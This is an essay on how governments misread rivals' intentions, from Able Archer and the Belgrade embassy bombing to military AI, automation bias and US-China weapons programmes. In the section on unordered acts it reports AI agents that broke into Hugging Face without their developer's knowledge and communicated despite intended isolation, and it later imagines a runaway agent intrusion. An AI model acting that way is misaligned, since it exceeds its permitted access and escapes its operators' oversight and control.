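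Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the reports of this alert and advised against raising American readiness. In a memorandum of January 1989, he asked what might have happened if he had advised otherwise. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research organisation in Washington, published the memorandum after the State Department had deleted it from an official history. Two senior CIA officials accepted part of his argument in their reply. They called the exercise routine but the Soviet alert worrisome, and wrote that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

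The board concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Miles, a historian who used the archives of several former Warsaw Pact states, thinks the Soviet leadership never feared that Able Archer was a cover for an attack.

| Point in dispute | President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| State of RYaN in 1983 | The computer model had been running since 1979 and sent the Politburo monthly reports | RYaN was still a research project, and its 292 indicators were not final until 1986 |
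| Reason for the air alert | Probably fear that the exercise might hide an attack | Normal counter-signalling during large NATO exercises |
| End of the alert | By 11 November | 9 November, the day on which NATO's scenario turned to nuclear use |
| Concern among leaders | Genuine, but its depth is hard to judge | The Politburo's next meeting discussed only domestic matters |

The two accounts of RYaN may disagree partly because the board describes a model of the balance of power, while Miles's documents mostly concern the warning indicators and the computer system that would analyse them. Even the board found no evidence that the model was connected to military plans, and it did not know how far the model's results influenced the Politburo.

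Miles has strong evidence about the exercise itself. An East German military assessment written beforehand described the scenario accurately and stated that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The East Germans had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. In September, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles, the officer on duty dismissed the warning and the General Staff promptly agreed. People who expected an attack would probably have been harder to convince that the warning was false. Miles also traces most accounts of a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for the British. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up.

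Soviet files, however, are much less open than East German or Czechoslovak ones, and historians can infer only a little about the mood in Moscow from an East German officer's calm. Some retired Soviet officials who later denied any scare may have wanted to protect their reputations. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes a speech from the KGB archives in Ukraine in which Andropov warned of a real risk of war. In February 1984, the Soviet General Staff's journal published a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression.

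These documents show that some Soviet officials seriously feared a first strike, but not that they expected one that November. Andropov told Mielke in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. There is also evidence of a partial Soviet military alert, but it does not support the popular story that Moscow came close to launching its missiles.

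The American side also misjudged Soviet fears. In estimates from May and August 1984, US intelligence analysts stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated Soviet warnings as propaganda. President Reagan had been less sure, writing in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. He then wondered what they had that anyone would want. A country that knows it has no plans to attack tends to find a rival's fear hard to understand.

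The board mainly criticized the analysts for settling on one explanation. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and estimate its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts think there is only a 20 percent chance that a rival's fear is genuine. If dismissing a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm and taking a fake one seriously would do 10, then dismissal does 20 units of harm on average and caution does 8. Caution is the better choice even though the fear is probably fake. The board's advice is sound even if Miles is right about Able Archer, because nobody in Washington had his documents in 1984.

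### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty people. NATO soon admitted responsibility, so the dispute was about why the embassy had been bombed.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave the American explanation to a congressional committee in July. The CIA had intended to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers knew the agency's street address and estimated its position from house numbers on parallel streets, a method too crude for aiming bombs. The databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved there in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted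 that it was the right building and told colleagues, but nobody stopped the mission.

The Chinese government told an American envoy that this explanation was not convincing. Many people in China could not believe that the world's most technically advanced armed forces had failed to find an embassy on a map. Crowds threw stones at the US embassy in Beijing, and President Jiang Zemin did not accept a call from Bill Clinton until 14 May. China suspended military contacts with the United States, along with talks on arms control and human rights. Scholars of the Chinese armed forces also say the bombing led to Project 995, a programme to speed up work on advanced weapons.

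The suspicion is understandable. Tenet's account required several offices in turn to make mistakes or fail to catch them, which looks improbable to anyone who sees a rival as a single, disciplined actor. But a deliberate attack was improbable too, because Washington wanted China not to block a settlement of the Kosovo war in the UN Security Council and had little to gain from killing Chinese citizens. A fair judgement has to compare both explanations rather than reject one because it sounds unlikely.

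Some doubt remains about whether the strike was an accident. In October 1999, the *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* quoted unnamed NATO officers who said it was deliberate because the embassy was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. The American and British governments denied this. No public document shows that an American leader ordered an attack on the embassy, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. If the American account is true, as seems likely, China misread American intentions. Historians still cannot say how many Chinese leaders privately believed the strike was deliberate, or how useful they found the public anger.

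The two governments limited the diplomatic damage. The United States paid compensation for the victims and the building, China paid for damage to American diplomatic property, and in November the two countries signed the trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. So even a deadly act that many people on one side believe was deliberate need not lead to uncontrolled escalation, though the weapons programme suggests that its effects can outlast the diplomatic dispute.

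### October 2020

In the weeks before the US presidential election of November 2020, American intelligence indicated that China feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, described this to the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2021 and said he was certain that President Donald Trump had not intended to attack.

Relations were already poor because of the pandemic, trade and American naval operations in the South China Sea. Drones added to the suspicion. In September 2020, the US Air Force practised with armed Reaper drones off California, and participants wore a shoulder patch showing a Reaper over a red outline of China. Reports then circulated in China that Washington might use these aircraft against Chinese-held islands to help Trump win the election. On 29 October, China's defence ministry said that the US defence secretary,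 Mark Esper, had denied the reports through military channels.

Milley telephoned General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, on 30 October and told him that the United States was not going to attack. By Milley's account, Esper had directed him to call, and eight people sat in on the conversation. He called Li again with a similar message on 8 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Li took both calls, whereas American officials could not get through to Chinese counterparts in crises in 2001 and 2023.

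No attack followed, and China is not known to have taken any drastic step. The call's effect is less clear. Milley could just as easily have given the same assurance if Trump had been planning an attack, so by Fearon's reasoning Li had little reason to believe it. The call may still have helped by telling the Chinese how Washington interpreted the situation and showing them that the Americans knew about their fear.

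Almost all the evidence comes from the American side. The intelligence remains secret, and there is no public Chinese record of what Xi Jinping or his generals believed. Chinese leaders may have been afraid, or some officials may have exaggerated their alarm to make the Americans more careful, as US analysts thought Soviet leaders were doing in 1984. The October 2020 episode is therefore good evidence that American officials believed China had misread them, but weaker evidence that it had.

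### When governments missed hostile intent

Governments have also trusted rivals that were about to attack. Yarhi-Milo shows that Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers in the 1930s repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances when they judged what he wanted. British officials still disagreed about his intentions after he openly broke treaties. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official who had distrusted Germany from the start, took many of its actions from 1934 onwards as signs of aggression, while Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, discounted many of them.

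Britain's military chiefs made a different mistake. They reasoned that Germany would not risk war until its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that those forces would not be ready before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The chiefs had counted weapons carefully, but Hitler did not share their idea of readiness.

Israeli military intelligence reasoned in a similar way in 1973. It believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When Egyptian troops gathered along the Suez Canal that autumn, the analysts accepted that they were on exercise. They had some reason for confidence, because Israel had raised its alert that spring and no attack had come. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked together. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had planned a limited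 war for political ends, and he did not need those weapons to fight it.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments warned publicly that it was coming. Several European governments saw the same troop build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the losses from conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January that Western warnings were causing panic, although he also had to consider his country's economy and morale. Many officials had reason to be cautious because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Russia did suffer heavy losses, as the French had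 expected, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin foresaw this too.

In these cases, officials judged what a sensible enemy would do by their own idea of good sense. The US advisory board called this mirror-imaging. It can also produce false alarms, because a government that would use an exercise to hide an attack will suspect a rival of doing the same. Miles notes that the Soviet Union used exercises as cover when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Egypt did the same in 1973, and Russia's build-up in Belarus in early 2022 was officially an exercise too. Soviet officers who feared in 1983 that Able Archer was cover for an attack were worrying about a tactic that governments do use.

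One error can also encourage the opposite error later. Many Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941, which came after Stalin had failed to act on many warnings. Their generation built a warning system meant never to miss another attack, and such a system will produce more false alarms.

### What the choice of cases does to the evidence

This handful of cases cannot show how often governments misread each other. Historians write about Able Archer and Belgrade because something alarming happened. They rarely study the many exercises and accidents that a rival interpreted correctly, because these leave few dramatic documents. Miles points out that so few nuclear cases are known that reinterpreting one changes the overall picture.

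When a government fails to see an attack coming, everyone soon finds out, but if it wrongly expects one and nothing happens, records of its fear may stay secret for decades.

Suppose a government judges 100 ambiguous acts, of which 10 are hostile and 90 are harmless. It misses 3 of the hostile acts and mistakes 9 of the harmless ones for hostile. Historians eventually learn of all 3 missed hostile acts but only 3 of the 9 false alarms. The two errors then look equally common in the published cases, although false alarms were three times as frequent. A critic could fairly reply that the government missed 30 percent of the real threats and misread only 10 percent of the harmless acts, so it was not suspicious enough. Historians rarely know how many harmless acts there were or how much harm each error did, and they would need to know both to judge whether the government was too suspicious or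 not suspicious enough.

Nobody fought a war over Able Archer, Belgrade or the fears of October 2020, and all three left witnesses who could describe how someone had kept calm. Studying only crises like these makes restraint seem more reliable than it is, but if we studied only the origins of great wars, misreadings would seem more dangerous than they usually are.

Secrecy distorts the sample further. Miles could challenge the established account of 1983 because East German and Czechoslovak files became public after those governments fell. China has not opened its files to a comparable extent, so most of what researchers know about Chinese fears of the United States comes from public statements, surveys and what American officials have chosen to reveal.

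## How does AI make a rival's intentions harder to read in a crisis?

When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese officials could at least assume that a person had chosen the target. AI weakens that assumption, because software can act without an order or fail in a way that looks like an attack. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that intentions are hard to verify because AI is opaque and changes quickly, so governments fear strategic miscalculation as well as technical accidents.

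### Acts that nobody ordered

Governments usually infer intent by assuming that someone wanted the result of an act. This fails when an autonomous system pursues its task in ways its operators did not choose. The victim sees a competent, purposeful act and mistakes it for government policy.

In July 2026, AI agents run by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), no government ordered the attack and OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying it out. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

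OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, about six weeks after the main events. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing would have had to decide much sooner whether to believe an American denial.

Junior commanders have always exceeded their instructions, so acts that no government ordered predate AI. More of these acts could even make a calm government less suspicious. Suppose a government finds 100 intrusions in its networks, and a rival ordered 50 of them. If software acting without orders adds another 100, the share that the rival ordered falls from a half to a quarter, so each intrusion is weaker evidence of hostility. But a rival could order an attack and blame the software. A government that expects this trick will reject the explanation even when it is true.

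The most familiar version of this fear is that an algorithm will launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. The centre expects AI's military effects to depend more on how organisations use it than on what any single model can do.

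### Faults that look like attacks

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. As systems become more autonomous and opaque, officials may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack.

Much simpler computers have already caused this kind of confusion. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs one case from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

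At 2:28, the North American air defence command, NORAD, reported that no sensor had detected a launch, but false missiles kept appearing on displays, including one at the Pentagon. According to a later Senate report, every command post was by then convinced that the data were wrong. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference at 2:49, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58.

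A faulty 47-cent chip had inserted the digit 2 into messages that NORAD sent continuously to test its circuits. The fault returned three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again.

The officers could see satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. The 2023 reconstruction attributes this partly to checklists that assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. Mistrust had therefore shaped the response before the warning appeared. An AI assessment could be harder to dismiss than a row of 2s, because a call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

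This history also gives some reason for calm. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held about 1,500 to 2,000 initial conferences a year over detected events, and judged fewer than 100 of those events a year to be potential threats to North America. They had never convened the top-level conference that would include the president. Starting bomber engines was also reversible. AI would increase the danger if its faults were more frequent or more convincing, or if it led governments to take steps they could not easily reverse.

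### Decision time and the "flash war"

AI can shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. A government that expects its rival to strike faster will feel pressure to decide sooner, with less time to look for an innocent explanation for the rival's actions. It then has to rely more on what it already believed about the rival.

The US military's Maven Smart System can condense hours or days of strike planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If a warning arrives 30 minutes before impact and analysis takes 2 minutes instead of 20, leaders have 28 minutes to think instead of 10. They lose that extra time if their armed forces use it to act earlier.

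The "flash war" argument is that automated systems could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. One side's software might detect a radar tracking its drones and start jamming it. The other side's software might classify the jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the jammer. Each system would be following its own rules, and the exchange could go through several rounds before a commander understood the first one. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices that largely reversed within about half an hour.

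Qi (2026) warns in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that a high-speed battlefield could exceed commanders' control and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is difficult to contain. The financial analogy is imperfect because exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship. However, a flash war requires both sides to let software use force, not just issue warnings. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, which would give governments years to work on limits. The argument that a flash war could happen rests on reasoning, analogy and simulations, not on a known battle between two AI systems.

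### Forged voices and false data

A forged recording could show a rival general ordering an attack. Analysts who already expect an attack might believe the recording too readily, and even if they doubted it, an angry public could press leaders to respond. A third country could make the recording and let the two rivals blame each other. Qi sees such material as a further shock to strategic stability when China and the United States are already highly alert to each other's intentions.

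False data inside a warning system could do more damage than a fake video online. The senators who investigated the alarms of 1980 worried that an adversary might insert stray data to confuse American operators. But operators trained to expect this may mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

Governments can check a suspicious recording against troop movements and intercepted communications, or ask the rival about it through a secure military line. Forgery may be more harmful when it makes officials doubt something true. General Milley's call to reassure General Li in 2020 would have reassured him even less if Li had suspected that software was imitating Milley's voice.

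### When people trust software too much

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can disagree with the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore an aid that has proved reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

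After most of their answers, participants received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and they did so in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

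The table shows the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest background | Peak, at an intermediate level | Highest background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

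People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most readily. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that such people know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise the technology's limits. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well when practising. Human advice changed more answers than AI advice when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but fewer when the adviser was still in testing.

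The percentages include people who rightly followed good advice, so they do not directly measure error. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The researchers also did not assign people different levels of AI knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, but trained operators may behave differently when lives are at stake.

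Over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents during operations in 2003, in which American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe both human and machine failures, including errors in the system for identifying friendly aircraft and an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

The cause of a much deadlier error, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is still disputed. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing US officials, that an investigation found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had used Maven to help select targets in the campaign. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted to see the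 investigation's results.

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). But the investigators also cited excessive use of Maven, faulty intelligence and obsolete images, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, which put the number of children killed at 123.

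These accounts are compatible, because officers could have ignored the software's alerts while trusting its list of targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported in October that the unpublished inquiry had left AI's role unresolved. The retired US general David Petraeus thinks a human probably made the final decision. Even if so, AI's role would remain unclear, because that person may simply have accepted the software's recommendation. In a crisis between great powers, the country attacked would have to interpret such a strike long before an inquiry finished.

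### What Petrov added to the machine

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer algorithm at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but he reported that the alarm was false.

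In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. The satellite's visual image did not confirm the launches. Petrov thought a sudden American attack unlikely even in such a tense period, and he expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He also knew the system was new and had produced false alarms before. Russia Matters adds that ground radars had detected nothing.

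According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite's infrared sensors registered the reflections as hot gas from missile engines.

Petrov had a theory of what the enemy wanted and how it would fight, which the algorithm lacked. But his theory could have been wrong, because a country could begin a war with a few missiles aimed at the other side's leaders, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would mistake that attack for a false alarm. An officer convinced that Washington was about to strike might also have taken the same five signals for a real attack.

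Podvig thinks the danger that night has been "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, and there is no evidence that any of the command centres above his, at the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, was ready to treat it as real. Even if they had, the most serious step available was a preliminary command that would make it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Under Soviet plans, leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering retaliation.

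Podvig also says the system's poor reputation helped reduce the danger, because operators were ready to doubt it. An alarm from a more reliable system is more likely to be real. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000 and the system would certainly detect one. If the system raises a false alarm on 1 night in 100, an alarm means about a 1 percent chance of a real attack. If it raises one on only 1 night in 10,000, the chance is about 50 percent. Operators who have the first system but believe they have the second will treat a 1 percent chance of attack as a 50 percent chance.

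### An intrusion, minute by minute

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states, one government finds an intruder in the network that carries its radar data. The intruder may be preparing the way for a missile strike, or it may be a spy, a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

The table shows two cases for this government. It initially puts the chance of a coming strike at 2 percent if mistrust is low and 20 percent if mistrust is high. In both cases, bomber crews start their engines if the estimate passes one-third, and airborne command posts take off if it passes one-half. The strength of each piece of evidence is an assumption.

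| Minute | What happens | Low mistrust | High mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software finds unknown code in the network | 2%: engineers investigate | 20%: engineers investigate and senior commanders join a call |
| 3 | Data from one radar stop arriving, which is three times as likely if a strike is coming | 6%: an officer tries to reach the radar crew | 43%: an officer tries to reach the radar crew, and bomber crews start their engines |
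| 6 | AI matches the code to tools the rival has used before, which is twice as likely if a strike is coming | 11%: officers keep looking for other explanations | 60%: airborne command posts take off |
| 9 | The radar crew reports that its own screens are clear, which is four times as likely if no strike is coming | 3%: engineers continue their work | 27%: commanders consider standing down |
| 11 | The rival reacts to any alert it has seen | 3%: the rival has seen no alert and does nothing | 60%: the rival's bomber crews start their engines, and commanders treat this as new evidence of a strike |
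| 14 | A recording appears of a rival general ordering an attack, which officers consider twice as likely if a strike is coming | 6%: officers check the recording and contact the rival | 75%: leaders discuss striking first |
| 20 | Engineers trace the code to a private company's runaway agent | The government demands an explanation from the company | Some officers suspect a cover story, and both sides' bombers remain ready |

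The choices in the two versions first differ sharply at minute 3, although the same evidence triples the odds of a strike in both. At minute 11, the distrustful government sees a response that its own alert provoked. If its commanders recognised this, their estimate of the chance of a strike would stay at 27 percent, and the recording would raise it to 43 percent instead of 75. They would keep the bombers ready but could land the command posts.

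Automation bias could push even the trusting government into an alert. The match at minute 6 suggests who wrote the code, but a third party may have copied it, and the match does not show why anyone used it. If officers treated such a match as ten times as likely before a strike as otherwise, instead of twice as likely, the low-mistrust estimate would jump from 6 to 38 percent and the bomber crews would start their engines. A working channel for AI incidents might help at this point if each side believed what the other said on it.

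Low mistrust is also risky. If the intruder was preparing a strike, the trusting government would have lost 20 minutes and might lose bombers that an earlier alert would have saved.

### Could AI make misreading rarer?

Better sensors can remove some false alarms. Forden and colleagues report that after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle. Sunlight could not blind both views at once. AI could make such comparisons across many more sensors. In June 1980, the human operators let the alert run for half an hour. A program that checked the displays against satellite and radar data could have flagged the contradiction within seconds.

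Some specialists have similar hopes for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that they want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for people to review. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm, though it examined civilian casualties, not how governments read each other.

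In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants both countries to consider the possible benefits. Software does not get tired, frightened or worried about its career. The KGB officers in London who sent alarming reports wanted to please Moscow, and a program would not have that reason to distort the evidence.

But a program can repeat its designers' mistakes even without human panic. The algorithm in Petrov's bunker falsely reported five missiles, and the RYaN computer model treated Soviet economic weakness as a sign that the danger of war was growing.

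## How do new military technologies feed mistrust in peacetime?

In the hypothetical intrusion, the distrustful government initially put the chance of a coming strike at 20 percent, and the trusting one put it at 2 percent. Governments form these starting estimates in peacetime, largely by watching what a rival buys and displays and what it writes about its plans. The United States and China have each had many such signs to watch since 2014.

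### From the Third Offset to an "AI-first" force

On 15 November 2014, the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a programme to restore the American lead in military technology, with robotics, autonomous systems and big data among its priorities. According to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014), he cited the rise of China and Russia, uncertain budgets and the Pentagon's need for the skills of private firms. He wrote in a memo to officials that "American dominance in key warfighting domains is eroding", according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Hagel, Pentagon say U.S. falling behind in warfare technology*. The plan became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon counted nuclear weapons as the first offset and the combination of stealth, precision weapons and the networks linking them as the second.

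Elsa Kania writes in a Hoover Institution study that American planners were reacting to Chinese and Russian progress in such networks, and to weapons that could keep US forces out of a region. But China had sped up some of its advanced weapons after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Each side can therefore present its own weapons programs as a response to the other's actions.

Two years later, the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, described the entire strategy as an effort to deter Russia and China. According to *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says* (Pellerin, 2016), he saw an "irony" in how both countries' belief that the United States was ahead was forcing them to spend heavily on new weapons. He still wanted them to believe it in ten years' time.

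Chinese military scholars had followed the Third Offset from the start. In October 2017, Xi Jinping called on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to accelerate "military intelligentization". The term covers the use of AI in everything from logistics to command, and the training and tactics that this requires. China's official explanation was that war was changing. Its 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research arm, singled out that phrase as a sign of new thinking. In the same white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority".

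American analysts saw a threat in the Chinese doctrine. CNAS (2017) reported that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when human thought could no longer keep up with combat, and warned that the PLA might be more willing than others to take humans out of the loop. The report showed what some officers were writing, but it was much weaker evidence of what China would do. The PLA has been opaque about its AI strategy and intentions, as War on the Rocks notes, so foreigners have had to study the debate among its officers.

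China was less secretive about its hardware. A state-owned defence company flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones, the last in May 2018, and official media publicised the tests. Kania also describes an exhibit in China's Military Museum in which a swarm attacks an aircraft carrier. Admiral Harry Harris, who shared the stage with Work in 2016, explained why governments publicise their weapons. He treated deterrence as capability multiplied by resolve and by signalling, so a weapon kept secret has no deterrent effect.

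On 28 August 2023, the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as a way to counter China's "biggest advantage", its mass of ships, missiles and people, and pointed to what such systems had achieved in Ukraine. Less than a year later, the senior Chinese officer quoted in the South China Morning Post complained that the United States was putting AI into weapons as fast as it could. Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline. The Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

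A few days after that deadline, on 3 September 2025, China held a parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of Japan's defeat. The parade included large underwater drones, uncrewed boats, four-legged robots, drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, and nuclear missiles designed to be launched from land, sea and air. Xi's guests included Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. President Trump told reporters that he did not see China and its partners as a coalition against the United States, then wrote online that the three leaders were conspiring against it.

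In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not fixed by law. One of his seven flagship projects would develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment usually refers to AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend.

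The public text of the strategy mentions adversaries and an "AI arms race" but never China. American readers assumed it meant China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) treats the strategy as part of a contest with China over which country can spread AI through its forces faster.

Chinese officials reacted first to the US National Defense Strategy, a gentler document published the same month, which promised to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and to seek more contact between the two armed forces. Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, told Washington in reply to stop exaggerating a Chinese military threat. In March he addressed military AI directly, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted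 use of American companies' models and had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance", almost the same charge China had made in 2019. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reports that he also said the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

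In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting that military use of AI was an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

### Why AI makes an arsenal harder to judge

Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Kania points out that observers can learn little about the quality of a Chinese drone swarm from its size, and can't tell how autonomous it is by watching it fly. Many of the most useful military uses of AI, such as better analysis of satellite images, leave no outward trace.

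Suppose a country parades 1,000 attack drones. With poor software, 100 would get through a rival's defences, and with good software 600 would. The rival cannot tell which software they carry, so it reasonably prepares for 600. If the true figure is 100, the rival's preparations are six times what the drones required, and the drones' owner will understandably wonder what the extra preparations are for.

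A country with poor military AI software could tell its rival so, but few armed forces would admit this, and by Fearon's argument the rival would have little reason to believe any that did.

Civilian research adds to the uncertainty. China has used an underwater glider, the Haiyi, for scientific work in the South China Sea, but Kania notes that it could also help detect foreign submarines. The Chinese internet company Baidu has run a joint laboratory with a military electronics institute to improve command systems. Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 to supply AI models to the Pentagon for any lawful government purpose, according to press reports summarised by Fudan University. The agreement includes wording against use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions. Such arrangements give a rival reason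 to treat progress at a commercial laboratory as military progress too.

Rapid change makes the problem worse, because an assessment of a rival's software can be out of date within months. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a model that American companies release to the public in May could be in military use in June. Perry World House points out that armed forces usually absorb new technology much more slowly. A cautious rival may still prepare for the faster timetable.

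AI also makes it harder to tell attack from defence. A program that finds weaknesses in computer networks can help engineers repair their own systems or break into someone else's. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers can warn of an attack or guide a first strike against the launchers. Nuclear planners worry most about its use in a first strike.

### Golden Dome and China's nuclear build-up

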